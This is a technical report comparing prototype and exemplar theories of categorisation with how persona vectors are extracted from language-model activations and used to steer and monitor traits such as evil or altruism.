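# Prototype and exemplar accounts of personas in language models, and what each implies for steering

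## What is a persona vector, and what would make a persona a prototype or a set of exemplars?

A persona vector is a direction in a language model's internal activity that is associated with a character or a character trait, such as malice, flattery or empathy. Researchers make one by averaging the model's activity over many responses that show the trait, then subtracting the average over responses that do not. They can add the vector to the model's activity to strengthen the trait, or subtract it to weaken the trait. They can also measure how far the activity points in that direction to detect changes in the model's character.

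Psychologists have two accounts of how people sort things into categories. On the prototype account, the mind represents a category by one summary point, and a thing belongs if it is close enough to that point. On the exemplar account, the mind keeps the individual cases, and a thing belongs if its similarities to them add up to enough. An averaged vector is a natural tool if language models represent personas as prototypes. If they represent a persona as a set of exemplars, the average may be unlike any of them, just as the average position of three towns may be an empty field.

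### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the list and adds it back in, so the list at any depth is the sum of the token's starting numbers and all the updates so far. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for each possible next token.

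The list of numbers at one layer for one token is an activation. It holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one, and researchers treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so single coordinates have no special standing. Interpretability researchers therefore look for meaningful directions. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes reading a property off an activation by dropping a perpendicular from the point to the line that represents the property. Where the perpendicular lands gives the strength of the property at that moment.

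Information also travels between tokens through a mechanism called attention. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, by Beckmann and Butlin's count. What the model computed about a character in the first line of a conversation is still available much later.

### Personas, and where they come from

In this report, a persona is a recognisable character with fairly stable traits and values that a model can write as, such as the default helpful assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) notes that researchers use "persona" interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character", and most persona vectors are strictly vectors for traits. Theories of categories still apply to a persona defined by a trait, such as "the evil persona", because many different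 characters can be evil and so belong to the same category.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an account of how a model comes to have personas. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text of every kind. To predict a speech by Barack Obama, or what a jealous colleague in a story will do next, it has to model the person, and so it learns to simulate many characters. Post-training then uses dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". In the formal statement of the persona selection model, each dialogue is evidence about who the Assistant is, which raises the weight of hypotheses that predict the Assistant's response and lowers the weight of those that predict something else. The result is still a probability distribution over possible Assistants, which the text of a conversation can shift further. Marks and colleagues expressly do not claim that the Assistant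 is a single coherent persona in all contexts.

There is good evidence that persona traits form before the Assistant does. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from saved copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B at different stages of pretraining. They found working vectors within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and early vectors could still steer the finished chat model. These results don't show what shape a persona has, since a distribution over characters can have one peak or many.

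### The extraction recipe

Runjin Chen and colleagues developed the standard method, and Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises their work. The details below come from several later studies that used the method with small changes.

To build a persona vector, researchers first choose a trait and describe it in ordinary language. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) describes altruistic responses as ones that stress benefit to other people, often to the speaker's disadvantage, with nothing expected in return. Researchers then prepare pairs of opposed system prompts, usually five. A system prompt is the standing instruction a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), one empathy prompt instructed the model to show deep understanding and compassion, and its opposite instructed the model to be detached and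 attend only to the facts. Researchers also prepare questions whose answers would show the trait, such as how to support a close friend who has just lost a job. *Neural Transparency* used 40 questions, which with five pairs of prompts gave 400 responses. Other studies used 20 or 50 questions.

Models do not always show the trait they are prompted to show, so a second language model acts as judge and scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait. Karny and colleagues kept responses to the positive prompts that scored above 50 and responses to the negative prompts that scored below 50. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, also required a score of at least 50 for coherence. This filter can discard many responses. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues worked with a model that had only been pretrained, 72% of response pairs passed if the prompt was a description of an evil character,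 and 14% if it was a dialogue. The vector therefore represents the kinds of evil that the prompts brought out and the judge recognised. It would leave out a mild, negligent kind that the judge scores at 40.

What remains is arithmetic. The researchers record the activation at a given layer for every token of a response and average over the tokens, which turns each response into a single point. They average those points within each of the two sets, which gives two centroids, and subtract one from the other. Write $h_l^{(i)}$ for the token-averaged activation of response $i$ at layer $l$, $D^+$ for the responses that show the trait and $D^-$ for those that do not. The persona vector is then

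$$v_l = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{i \in D^+} h_l^{(i)} \; - \; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{j \in D^-} h_l^{(j)}$$

This is a difference of means. Both sets of responses answer the same questions and come from the same model, so the subtraction cancels much of the information about topic and grammar. Any other difference between the sets remains. For example, if the evil responses also tend to be more theatrical, the vector partly represents theatricality. Researchers usually choose a layer around the middle of the model or somewhat later.

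The same averaging works for whole characters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and uses the direction from the average role to the default assistant as a measure of how assistant-like a model is at a given moment.

### Steering and monitoring

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of the vector to the residual stream while the model writes:

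$$h_l \leftarrow h_l + \alpha\, v_l$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the trait and a negative one pushes it away. Sun and Zhang gave the open model Qwen 2.5-7B an imaginary $100 and asked how much it would hand to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering, and up to $55 with the altruism vector at strength 3. Negative strengths down to −2 made the model slightly more selfish, but beyond that its offers rose again, so Sun and Zhang suggested that selfishness and altruism may not be opposite ends of one axis. At extreme strengths, the model's reasoning stopped matching its choices, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

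Steering also changes more than the trait. Wu and Henriksson steered models towards seven traits and their opposites while the models answered school exam questions. Steering the small model Qwen3-4B towards humour lowered its average score by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, and steering it towards the opposite of any of the seven traits also lowered the quality of its answers. The scores of the larger Qwen3-32B barely changed.

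For monitoring, nothing is added. One takes the model's activation and computes its projection on the vector:

$$s = \frac{h_l \cdot v_l}{\lVert v_l \rVert}$$

A high $s$ means the activation lies far along the trait's direction. This projection is the simplest kind of probe, which is any simple classifier or projection that reads a property from activations. In Anthropic's experiments, the projection on the evil vector rose before the model began an evil response. Karny and colleagues used this in a tool for people who design their own chatbots. The tool projects the activation at the last token of the user's system prompt on a set of trait vectors and shows the chatbot's likely personality before it has written anything. Anthropic has also used persona vectors to screen training data and to limit unwanted changes of character during training.

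### One evil persona, two accounts

Suppose a model can write as three harmful characters. The first is a cartoon villain who gloats and threatens. The second is a cold but courteous manipulator who flatters people while cutting them off from their friends. The third is a careless adviser who recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine because he can't be bothered to look up the safe one. A judge might well score all three as evil.

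On the prototype account, the model has one typical evil character, and each of the three is evil to the degree that it resembles that character. Perhaps the manipulator is nearly typical, the villain an exaggeration and the adviser a marginal case. On the exemplar account, the model has traces of many particular evil characters instead of a typical one. A new careless adviser counts as evil because it resembles other careless advisers, and the villain hardly matters. The cluster account lies between the two and holds that the model has a few local averages, say one each for villains, manipulators and advisers. Psychologists have given these ideas exact mathematical forms, but the plain versions are enough to show why it matters when someone averages over all three characters.

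### Why a working vector does not decide between them

The recipe returns an average however the model represents the characters internally. For example, a model's activations might have only three numbers, with all its harmless responses at (0, 0, 0). In one version of this model, the villain, the manipulator and the adviser all lie close to (3, 3, 3). In another, the villain lies at (9, 0, 0), the manipulator at (0, 9, 0) and the adviser at (0, 0, 9). The recipe gives the vector (3, 3, 3) for both, although in the second version that point is about 7.3 units from each character and only 5.2 from the harmless responses. Every character in both versions has a projection of about 5.2 onto this vector, so the monitor works equally well in both, and its success at detection can't show which version it is monitoring.

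Results from a real model are a reason to take this worry seriously. Moskvoretskii and colleagues made three evil vectors for OLMo-3-7B from three kinds of prompt: a description of a character, a dialogue and a short story. The cosine similarity between any two of them was below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Steering with these vectors raised the judge's evil score by an average of 12.8, 9.9 and 12.2 points respectively, from a starting level of 1.6. A fourth vector, made from the pooled responses, raised it by 12.4. But two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a cosine similarity near 0, so the three vectors do share something, and that shared part may cause the rise in scores. These results could come from one prototype measured in three ways or from three separate groups of cases.

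There is also a general mathematical reason why steering proves little about representation. Many small changes to an activation have no effect on the model's output, because the later layers do not respond to them. Adding one of those changes to a working steering vector gives a different vector that works just as well. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that infinitely many directions have equivalent effects on behaviour, so behavioural tests alone cannot show which of them the model uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a steering experiment identifies a control handle, and that it takes further evidence to show that the model represents the concept. Similarly, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) argues that swapping one activation for another and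 adding a fixed direction can both change a model's answer but support different conclusions about the computation behind it.

Sorting things correctly by comparing them with an average also doesn't prove that a model uses a prototype. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports a test of two ways to classify everyday objects, using the same representations from language models. Comparing each object with the average of a category was correct for 90.9% of objects, and comparing it with individual members was correct for 87.5%. The researchers applied both methods from outside the model, so these results show that the representations support either method, but not which one, if either, the model relies on.

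### Three questions

"Is the persona a prototype?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is how the cases are arranged in activation space. The responses of the villain, the manipulator and the adviser may form a single compact cloud, a few clumps or a wide scatter. Researchers can check this directly by examining the spread of the individual activations before averaging them. A wide scatter does not rule out a prototype, since responses also differ in topic and wording, which spreads the points too.

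A model's persona state is whatever in its activations determines which character it is writing as. Given a prompt or half a conversation, the model might arrive at this state by matching the text to a summary of evil characters, or by drawing on particular characters from its training data or on examples earlier in the same conversation.

The effect of steering also depends on how later layers respond to the resulting state. In the scattered version of the imaginary model, steering a harmless response with the average vector moves it to (3, 3, 3). If later layers respond to the total of the three numbers, the model turns evil as it would for a real villain, whose total is also 9. If they respond to each number only when it exceeds 5, the same steering has no effect, and steering twice as strongly produces all three kinds of evil at once.

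Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R²A*, separate the last two of these questions in a formula. They write $x$ for the task, $p$ for the description of the persona, $z$ for the persona state and $\tau$ for the full output:

$$\pi(\tau \mid x, p) = \int q(z \mid x, p)\, P(\tau \mid x, z)\, dz$$

The term $q$ describes how a state is selected, and $P$ describes how that state is expressed in text. Zhang and colleagues wanted to explain why the same persona prompt helped a model on some tasks and hurt it on others. In their analysis, the fault can lie at either stage. They do not assume that the model has a separate part for each stage, or say where in the activations $z$ might be.

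A model could be exemplar-like at one stage and prototype-like at the next. It might detect an evil character by its resemblance to many particular ones, and then set a single direction in the residual stream that every later layer uses to represent "evil". An averaged vector would steer such a model very well, so successful steering doesn't show that the model detects evil by comparison with a prototype.

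## How did psychologists tell prototypes from exemplars?

Psychologists could observe which category a person chose, how quickly, and with what mistakes, but not what the person had stored. So they wrote the prototype and exemplar accounts as formulas that predict choices, then looked for sets of objects for which their predictions differ. Decades of these experiments did not settle the question in favor of either account, but they showed when people's choices fit one formula better than the other. They also showed how easily a flexible formula can fit data produced by the process the other account describes.

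### The two models as formulas

Both models treat a thing as a point whose coordinates are its features, such as size or colour. In the prototype model that Stephen Reed set out in *Pattern Recognition and Categorization* (1972), a learner stores one central point for each category and puts a new item in the category whose central point is nearest. The distance from an item $x$ to a prototype $P$ is a sum over features:

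$$d(x, P) = \sum_k w_k\,|x_k - P_k|$$

The weight $w_k$ represents the attention the learner pays to feature $k$. The prototype has the average value of any feature that varies by degree, such as length, and the most common value of any other feature. Medin and Schaffer (1978) point out in *Context Theory of Classification Learning* that people who have seen red and blue examples don't act as if they had seen purple ones.

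Medin and Schaffer proposed that people classify a new item by recalling stored cases that resemble it, without using any central point. In their model, the learner tends to choose the category whose cases resemble the item more in total. To compare two items, the model scores each matching feature 1 and each mismatching feature between 0 and 1, then multiplies the scores. One important mismatch can therefore outweigh many matches. For example, a mannequin resembles a human in most visible ways, but it isn't alive, and that mismatch can bring the product close to zero.

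Robert Nosofsky extended this "context model" to features that vary continuously, in *Attention, Similarity, and the Identification-Categorization Relationship* (1986). The result, the generalised context model, is the standard exemplar model. It has three steps:

$$d_{ij} = \sum_k w_k\,|x_{ik} - x_{jk}|, \qquad \eta_{ij} = e^{-c\,d_{ij}}, \qquad P(A \mid i) = \frac{\sum_{j \in A} \eta_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in A} \eta_{ij} + \sum_{j \in B} \eta_{ij}}$$

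The first step measures the distance between the new item $i$ and a stored case $j$, using attention weights $w_k$ that sum to 1. The second converts distance into similarity, which falls off exponentially at a rate set by the sensitivity $c$. The third is the choice rule, which makes the probability of choosing category A equal to A's share of the total similarity. Medin and Schaffer's multiplication rule is a special case. The exponential of a sum is a product, so each mismatch on a two-valued feature multiplies the similarity by $e^{-c w_k}$.

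Suppose category A has cases at 1 and 9 on a line and category B has cases at 4 and 6. Both averages are 5, so every item is equally far from the two prototypes, and the prototype model gives each category a probability of 0.5. In the exemplar model with $c = 1$, an item at 9 has a summed similarity of $e^{0} + e^{-8} \approx 1.000$ to category A and $e^{-3} + e^{-5} \approx 0.057$ to category B, so the probability of choosing A is $1.000 / 1.057$, or about 0.95.

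An item at 5 is exactly the average of category A, yet the exemplar model assigns it to B with probability 0.95, because B's cases are next to it and A's are four units away. A persona vector made by averaging activations could have the same problem if the average lies closer to examples of a different persona.

But the answer depends on the sensitivity. With $c = 0.1$, similarity falls so slowly with distance that all four cases count almost equally, and the probability that the item at 9 belongs to A drops to 0.52. At such low sensitivity, an exemplar model gains little from storing particular cases.

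### Prototypes that nobody had seen

Michael Posner and Steven Keele published the classic experiments in favour of prototypes in *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas* (1968). They made random patterns of dots and distorted each pattern by moving its dots. Participants learned to sort the distorted versions without seeing the originals. In a later test, they sorted the originals well too.

Many laboratories repeated this with dots, faces, letter strings and biographical descriptions. In Medin and Schaffer's review of the results, people classified the unseen prototype almost as quickly and accurately as the items they had practised on, and better than other new items. After several days, performance had fallen more on the practised items than on the prototype. People seemed to store both a summary and some particular cases, and to forget the cases first.

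Medin and Schaffer showed that stored cases alone could produce both results. The prototype usually resembles many cases of its own category and few of the other, so its summed similarity is high even though nobody has stored it. They treated forgetting as stored cases becoming harder to tell apart. In one worked example, they raised the similarity score for a mismatch from 0.10 to 0.40. Predicted accuracy fell from 91% to 63% on a practised item, but only from 91% to 69% on a new one. The practised item lost more because it had relied on an exact match in memory, which helps less when stored cases are harder to tell apart.

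Nearly every model predicts good performance on unseen prototypes, as Reed had already noticed, so this result, which had seemed the best evidence for a stored summary, barely helps to choose between models. Psychologists needed categories in which closeness to the prototype and closeness to particular cases predict opposite results.

### Five cases against four

Medin and Schaffer designed such a pair of categories, and it became the most heavily used one in the field. The items were cards with geometric shapes that differed in colour, form, size and number. Each feature had two values, which one can write as 1 and 0:

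| Category | Practised items | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111 | 1111 |
| B | 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000 | 0000 |

The important comparison is between 1110 and 1010, both in category A. The item 1110 shares three features with the prototype 1111, while 1010 shares only two of the same three, so a prototype model can never make 1010 the easier item, however a learner distributes attention. An exemplar model predicts that people will confuse 1110 with category B more often than 1010, because 1110 differs by a single feature from one other A item and two B items, while 1010 differs by a single feature from two other A items and no B item.

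Thirty-two adults practised with feedback for up to 16 passes through the nine cards. They made more mistakes on 1110 than on 1010, as the exemplar model predicts, averaging 4.9 and 3.3. Across all nine cards, the rank order of mistakes correlated 0.99 with the context model's predictions and 0.81 with those of a general additive model, of which the prototype model is one form.

The result was less clear with schematic faces, which varied in eye height, eye separation, nose length and mouth height. People made an average of 5.5 mistakes on 1110 and 4.2 on 1010, but the difference was statistically reliable only among the 14 of 32 participants who mastered the task. In a later speed test, all 14 responded faster to 1010.

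The evidence from after learning is much weaker. In the final test with cards, participants classified 1010 correctly 88% of the time and 1110 correctly 78% of the time, but their ratings of the two items, which combined choice and confidence, did not differ reliably. The models' rank correlations with test choices were also nearly the same (0.81 for the context model and 0.79 for the additive model). Participants also had to say whether each card was new, and none ever correctly identified 1111 as new.

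Later researchers used these "5-4 categories" so often that J. David Smith and John Paul Minda could reanalyse 30 sets of results from eight articles. Their paper, *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000), argues that the case for exemplars depended too heavily on this one design. The categories are small, poorly structured and hard to learn, which encourages people to memorise the items. *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (Zubek and Kuncheva, 2018) cites an experiment in which only 36 of 96 people completed even one error-free pass through the nine items in 32 attempts.

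Smith and Minda also traced the exemplar model's better fit to a single feature of the data, people's better performance on items they had practised. An exemplar model predicts this advantage automatically, because a stored item is perfectly similar to itself. Other models fitted equally well once they had some way to reproduce it. An important qualitative result that exemplar theory predicts did not appear in the 30 data sets overall. I would put more weight on this reanalysis than on any single 5-4 experiment, though it shows only that the design was poor evidence for exemplars, and people may still use them.

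### Early learning and larger categories

Before that reanalysis, Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, had compared the two models on larger categories and at earlier stages of learning. Most experiments had compared them only at the end of training, when people had seen the same few items many times. Smith and Minda used six-letter nonsense words, with seven words in each category. In one version, each category contained its prototype (such as "banuly"), five words that differed from the prototype by one letter, and an exception that shared five letters with the other category's prototype. Sixteen people learned this version over 560 trials. Smith and Minda fitted both models to each person's data separately, because averaging hides individual patterns.

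For more than 200 trials, people improved steadily on the prototypes but not on the exceptions, which they kept putting in the wrong category even though the computer corrected them each time. No setting of the exemplar model could reproduce this. Settings that matched people's poor performance on the exceptions underpredicted their performance on the prototypes by an average of 19%, and settings that matched the prototypes overpredicted the exceptions by 44%. When people later began to learn the exceptions, the prototype model could not fit their performance.

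The table gives each model's squared error in predicting people's choices, summed over the words and averaged over people, so lower is better. Only the first two rows, which cover the same categories, can be compared with each other, because the third sums the error over fewer words.

| Categories | Trials | Prototype model | Exemplar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven words each, with an exception | First 168 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
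| Seven words each, with an exception | Last 168 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Four words each, poorly separated | Last 168 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

With four words in each category, the prototype model had no advantage at any stage. It had an early lead with larger categories in three of four comparisons. The one failure involved categories without exceptions, where the models' predictions are harder to tell apart.

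*Are there representational shifts during category learning?* (2002) reports experiments that followed individual learners and found that they extended a category to new items in different ways. Results averaged across learners may therefore fit neither the prototype model nor the exemplar model, even if each person's results fit one of them.

### How each model can imitate the other

Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied in *Exemplar and Prototype Models Revisited* (2002). They objected to the choice rule in Smith and Minda's exemplar model. Under that rule, a person who finds 80% of the total similarity in category A chooses A 80% of the time. A real person might choose A nearly every time, because the evidence favours it. Nosofsky and Zaki therefore raised each category's summed similarity $S$ to a power $\gamma$ before comparing them:

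$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{S_A^{\gamma}}{S_A^{\gamma} + S_B^{\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma$ above 1, the exemplar model predicts that people choose the better-supported category more consistently. It could then fit the data that the prototype model had previously fit better. Smith and Minda replied that the extra parameter simply let it behave like a prototype model.

A short derivation shows how the imitation works. Take similarity to be $e^{-c d^2}$, a common variant that uses squared straight-line distance. Let $m$ be the average of a category's $n$ cases and let $V$ be their mean squared distance from it. The mean squared distance from any item $x$ to the cases is exactly $\lVert x - m \rVert^2 + V$. When $c$ is small, the summed similarity is therefore close to

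$$S \approx n\, e^{-c\left(\lVert x - m \rVert^2 + V\right)}$$

The individual cases no longer appear, only their number, average and spread. If two categories have the same number of cases and the same spread, only their averages distinguish them. A small $c$ would normally make choices close to random, but a large $\gamma$ makes them less random. The exemplar model then makes the same predictions as a prototype model with sensitivity $c\gamma$.

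Prototype models can also imitate exemplar models. A prototype model with a separate memory for practised items can reproduce much of what exemplar models predict, as the 30 reanalysed data sets showed. A prototype model with enough prototypes per category becomes an exemplar model. Zubek and Kuncheva argue that, technically, the two theories differ only in how many points represent a category.

Researchers can still tell the models apart. In *Does Response Scaling Cause the Generalized Context Model to Mimic a Prototype Model?* (2007), Jay Myung, Mark Pitt and Daniel Navarro found that the extra parameter, $\gamma$, can make the exemplar model more flexible without necessarily making it mimic a prototype model. The two models were easy to distinguish once the comparison penalised flexibility. A good fit on its own is therefore weak evidence about what a person has stored, but it is stronger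 evidence if the model could easily have failed to fit.

### From one point to many

If prototype and exemplar models differ only in how many points represent a category, models between the two extremes are also worth considering. Wolf Vanpaemel and Gert Storms included these in their varying abstraction model, described in *In Search of Abstraction* (2008). The model divides a category's cases into groups in every possible way, replaces each group with its average, and applies the exemplar formulas to the averages. One group gives a prototype model, and one group per case gives an exemplar model. Five cases can be grouped in 52 ways and four cases in 15, so the 5-4 categories have $52 \times 15 = 780$ possible representations, of which earlier comparisons had tried two. Vanpaemel and Storms reanalysed four data sets that other researchers had used to argue against any abstraction, and found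 support for partial abstraction.

SUSTAIN, a model by Bradley Love, Medin and Todd Gureckis (2004), describes how a learner might arrive at an intermediate number of points. It starts with one cluster and adds another when it makes a surprising mistake. Suppose it is given the four cases on the line in the order 1, 4, 6, 9. It makes a cluster for A at 1. It then wrongly classifies the case at 4 as an A, so it makes a cluster for B there. The case at 6 is nearest to the B cluster and is a B, so the cluster moves towards 5. The case at 9 is also nearest to the B cluster but is an A, so it gets its own cluster. Category B ends up with something like a prototype and category A with two exemplars. Clusters can also account for Smith and Minda's nonsense words, with one for the typical words and another for each exception.

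Gregory Ashby and Leola Alfonso-Reese put all these models in a common frame in *Categorization as Probability Density Estimation* (1995). On their reading, to learn a category is to estimate how likely it is to produce each possible item. Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths (2024), in *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning*, summarise the correspondence. A prototype model assumes a distribution of fixed shape, such as a bell curve, and estimates its centre. An exemplar model puts a small bump on every case and adds up the bumps, which statisticians call kernel density estimation:

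$$\hat{p}(x \mid A) = \frac{1}{n_A} \sum_{j \in A} K(x - x_j)$$

Here $K$ is the shape of the bump and corresponds to similarity. A cluster model is a mixture of a few bell curves per category.

A prototype model can misclassify items if it ignores how much each category varies. Zubek and Kuncheva give the example of a sphere halfway in size between a basketball and a watermelon, which is more likely to be a watermelon because watermelons vary more in size. Accounting for variation also corrects the prototype model's error in the example on the line. Category A has a standard deviation of 4 and B has one of 1, so a prototype model that fits a bell curve to each category assigns the item at 9 to A with probability above 0.99. The model can therefore easily distinguish two categories with the same average without storing individual cases. However, its bell curve for A is still inaccurate, because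 it peaks at 5, where A has no cases.

In statistics, an estimate that assumes a fixed shape needs few cases but goes wrong when the shape is wrong, while a kernel estimate can follow any shape if it has enough cases. People learning a category seem to start with a fixed shape, expecting a single typical case, and give it up when feedback goes against it. In *Distributional Expectations and the Induction of Category Structure*, Flannagan, Fried and Holyoak (1986) taught people categories whose members had either one peak or several. People learned the single-peaked categories faster, and early in learning they responded to the others as if they too had a single peak. The prototype model's early success in Smith and Minda's experiments fits this pattern.

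### Evidence from the brain

Brain imaging gave psychologists evidence beyond people's choices. In *Decoding the Brain's Algorithm for Categorization from Its Neural Implementation* (2013), Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Love scanned people who had learned the 5-4 categories. They used each model to predict how the internal response should vary from item to item. Brain activity during people's decisions was more consistent with the exemplar model. Both sides of the dispute should have expected this result, since the 5-4 design encourages memorisation.

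Caitlin Bowman, Takako Iwashita and Dagmar Zeithamova designed a task to encourage both prototype and exemplar representations. In *Tracking Prototype and Exemplar Representations in the Brain Across Learning* (2020), they report that during learning, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the hippocampus tracked the prototype model's predictions, while activity in the inferior frontal gyrus and the lateral parietal cortex tracked the exemplar model's. In the final test, they found only the prototype signal. This is the most direct evidence that one person can hold both representations of the same category, but a brain signal that tracks a model's predictions does not prove that the region performs the model's computation.

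Zubek and Kuncheva describe a different kind of coexistence between prototypes and exemplars. Marius Cătălin Iordan and colleagues showed people pictures that varied in how typical they were of their categories. In most of the relevant brain activity, typical examples produced patterns similar to those of other category members. In one region, the least typical examples did this instead. Perhaps the brain stores unusual cases as well as typical ones, much as SUSTAIN gives an exception its own cluster.

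In *How do we generalize?*, Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021), a group of neuroscientists and psychologists with differing views, tried to settle the wider question of how people generalise from experience. They began by opposing summary representations to separate memories that people combine when they need an answer, and ended in broad agreement that people probably use both. Someone with only exemplars might combine them during a decision and then store the result as a summary. They also warned against inferring the mechanism from the behaviour, since either one could produce a correct generalisation.

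### Categories of people

Psychologists have also asked these questions about categories such as "extravert", which are closer to personas than dots and nonsense words are, and the evidence developed in a similar way.

Nancy Cantor and Walter Mischel made the case for prototypes. In *Traits as Prototypes* (1977), participants read about a character whose traits suggested an extravert or an introvert, and later judged which trait words they had read. They tended to be confident they had seen words that fitted the type but had not appeared. Cantor and Mischel took this to mean that readers had matched the character to a stored prototype and filled in the rest from it. In *Prototypes in Person Perception* (1979), they arranged types of people in levels, for example from "extravert" down to "public relations type" and then "door-to-door salesman". The middle level gave the best balance between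 rich descriptions and clear differences from other types. A broad trait such as extraversion may therefore cover several narrower, more vivid characters.

The exemplar model can explain false memories of this kind without a prototype. Nosofsky applied it to memory as well as classification in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*. In the model, an item feels familiar when its total similarity to stored cases is high enough, so an unseen item can feel familiar because it resembles many things a person has seen. Medin and Schaffer had found this pattern with cards. People correctly called an unseen card new 38% of the time when it closely resembled two practised cards, but only 24% when it resembled four. In the same way, "outgoing" could feel familiar to someone who has just read "sociable", "lively" and "talkative".

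In *Exemplar-Based Model of Social Judgment* (1992), Eliot Smith and Michael Zárate adapted the generalised context model by letting social circumstances change its attention weights. A person's goals, self-image and group memberships affect which features of other people stand out. An observer with the same stored cases might therefore compare a lawyer to other lawyers in a courtroom but to other parents at a school gate. A single encounter can also affect later judgements. In experiments by Pawel Lewicki (1985), participants who had been treated curtly by an experimenter later tended to avoid a different person who looked like her. A prototype summarises many people, so one unpleasant meeting should hardly change it.

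In *Development and Mental Representation of Stereotypes* (1996), Jeffrey Sherman found that people who knew little about a new group relied on particular members, while people with more experience relied on an abstract impression. Smith and Minda found the reverse with nonsense words. The tasks may explain the difference. Smith and Minda's participants saw the same 14 words again and again, so memorising them helped. Someone who keeps meeting new members of a group gains little from remembering each one.

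Both accounts also assume that the best example of a category is near its members, either near their average or near many of them individually, but some categories violate this assumption. In work published in 1985, Lawrence Barsalou found that people organise some categories around an ideal instead. He studied categories that serve a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet. The best example of a diet food has as few calories as possible, fewer than the average diet food. Peter Borkenau's *Traits as Ideal-Based and Goal-Derived Social Categories* (1990) extends the argument to personality. On this view, the best example of an extravert is someone extremely outgoing, and the average extravert is only a moderate example. If "evil" works the same way, the gloating cartoon villain is the best example of an evil character, and an average of the villain, the courteous manipulator and the careless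 adviser is a rather poor one.

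## What does each account predict when an averaged vector is used?

The psychologists' formulas give the probability that an item belongs to a category. They also give the direction in which moving the item raises that probability fastest, which is a natural direction for steering a language model. If a persona is one compact cloud of activations around a prototype, this direction is the same for every starting activation, so one averaged vector can work for every input. If a persona is a set of scattered cases, the direction depends on the current activation.

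Deriving these directions requires an assumption about the model's later layers. The simplest assumption is that a model writes as a persona when its activation lies among that persona's activations. However, later layers may respond to something cruder, such as a total.

### One compact cloud

Let $p_+(h)$ be the density of the persona's activations at a point $h$, and $p_-(h)$ the density of neutral activations there. The logarithm of $p_+(h)/p_-(h)$ measures the evidence that an activation at $h$ comes from the persona, and its gradient points in the direction in which this evidence grows fastest. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) interprets several published steering methods as steps along this gradient, each with its own assumptions about the two densities.

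On the simplest prototype account, both groups form bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds, with centres $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. They share a covariance $\Sigma$, a matrix that records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The gradient is then

$$\nabla_h \log\frac{p_+(h)}{p_-(h)} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - h) - \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_- - h) = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

The first term pulls towards the persona's centre and the second pushes away from the neutral centre. The current activation $h$ cancels, so the direction is the same for every $h$. If each cloud has a spread of 1 in every direction, $\Sigma^{-1}$ changes nothing and the result is the persona vector. Otherwise, $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks the features that vary a lot within each cloud.

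Suppose evil responses score 1 higher than neutral ones on both malice and theatricality, but the variance within each group is 1 for malice and 9 for theatricality. The raw difference of means is (1, 1), and the corrected direction is (1, 0.11). As a probe, the raw difference separates the groups by 0.63 standard deviations and the corrected direction by 1.05, because the corrected direction gives less weight to theatricality, which is a noisier sign of evil than malice.

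For steering, the raw difference is better justified. Evil responses are more theatrical on average, and a push along (1, 0.11) would leave that out. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the least-effort way to move one Gaussian cloud onto another with the same covariance is to shift every point by the raw difference of means. The prototype account therefore supports two fixed directions, one for reading a persona and one for producing it. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that these directions coincide exactly when the difference of means lies along one of the cloud's principal axes. *Genesis Steering* (2026) uses a related symmetry condition to show when the difference of means is also the shortest way across the boundary between the groups.

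In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions for probing and steering in three open models. The directions ranged from a covariance-corrected difference to the raw one, and each was applied at a strength that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. The best probes were towards the corrected end. They scored a random example of the concept above a random non-example 96–98% of the time, against 60–89% for the raw difference. But for truthfulness, the best probe changed the models' answers only 21–64% as much as the raw difference did. The best directions for steering were nearer the raw difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment).

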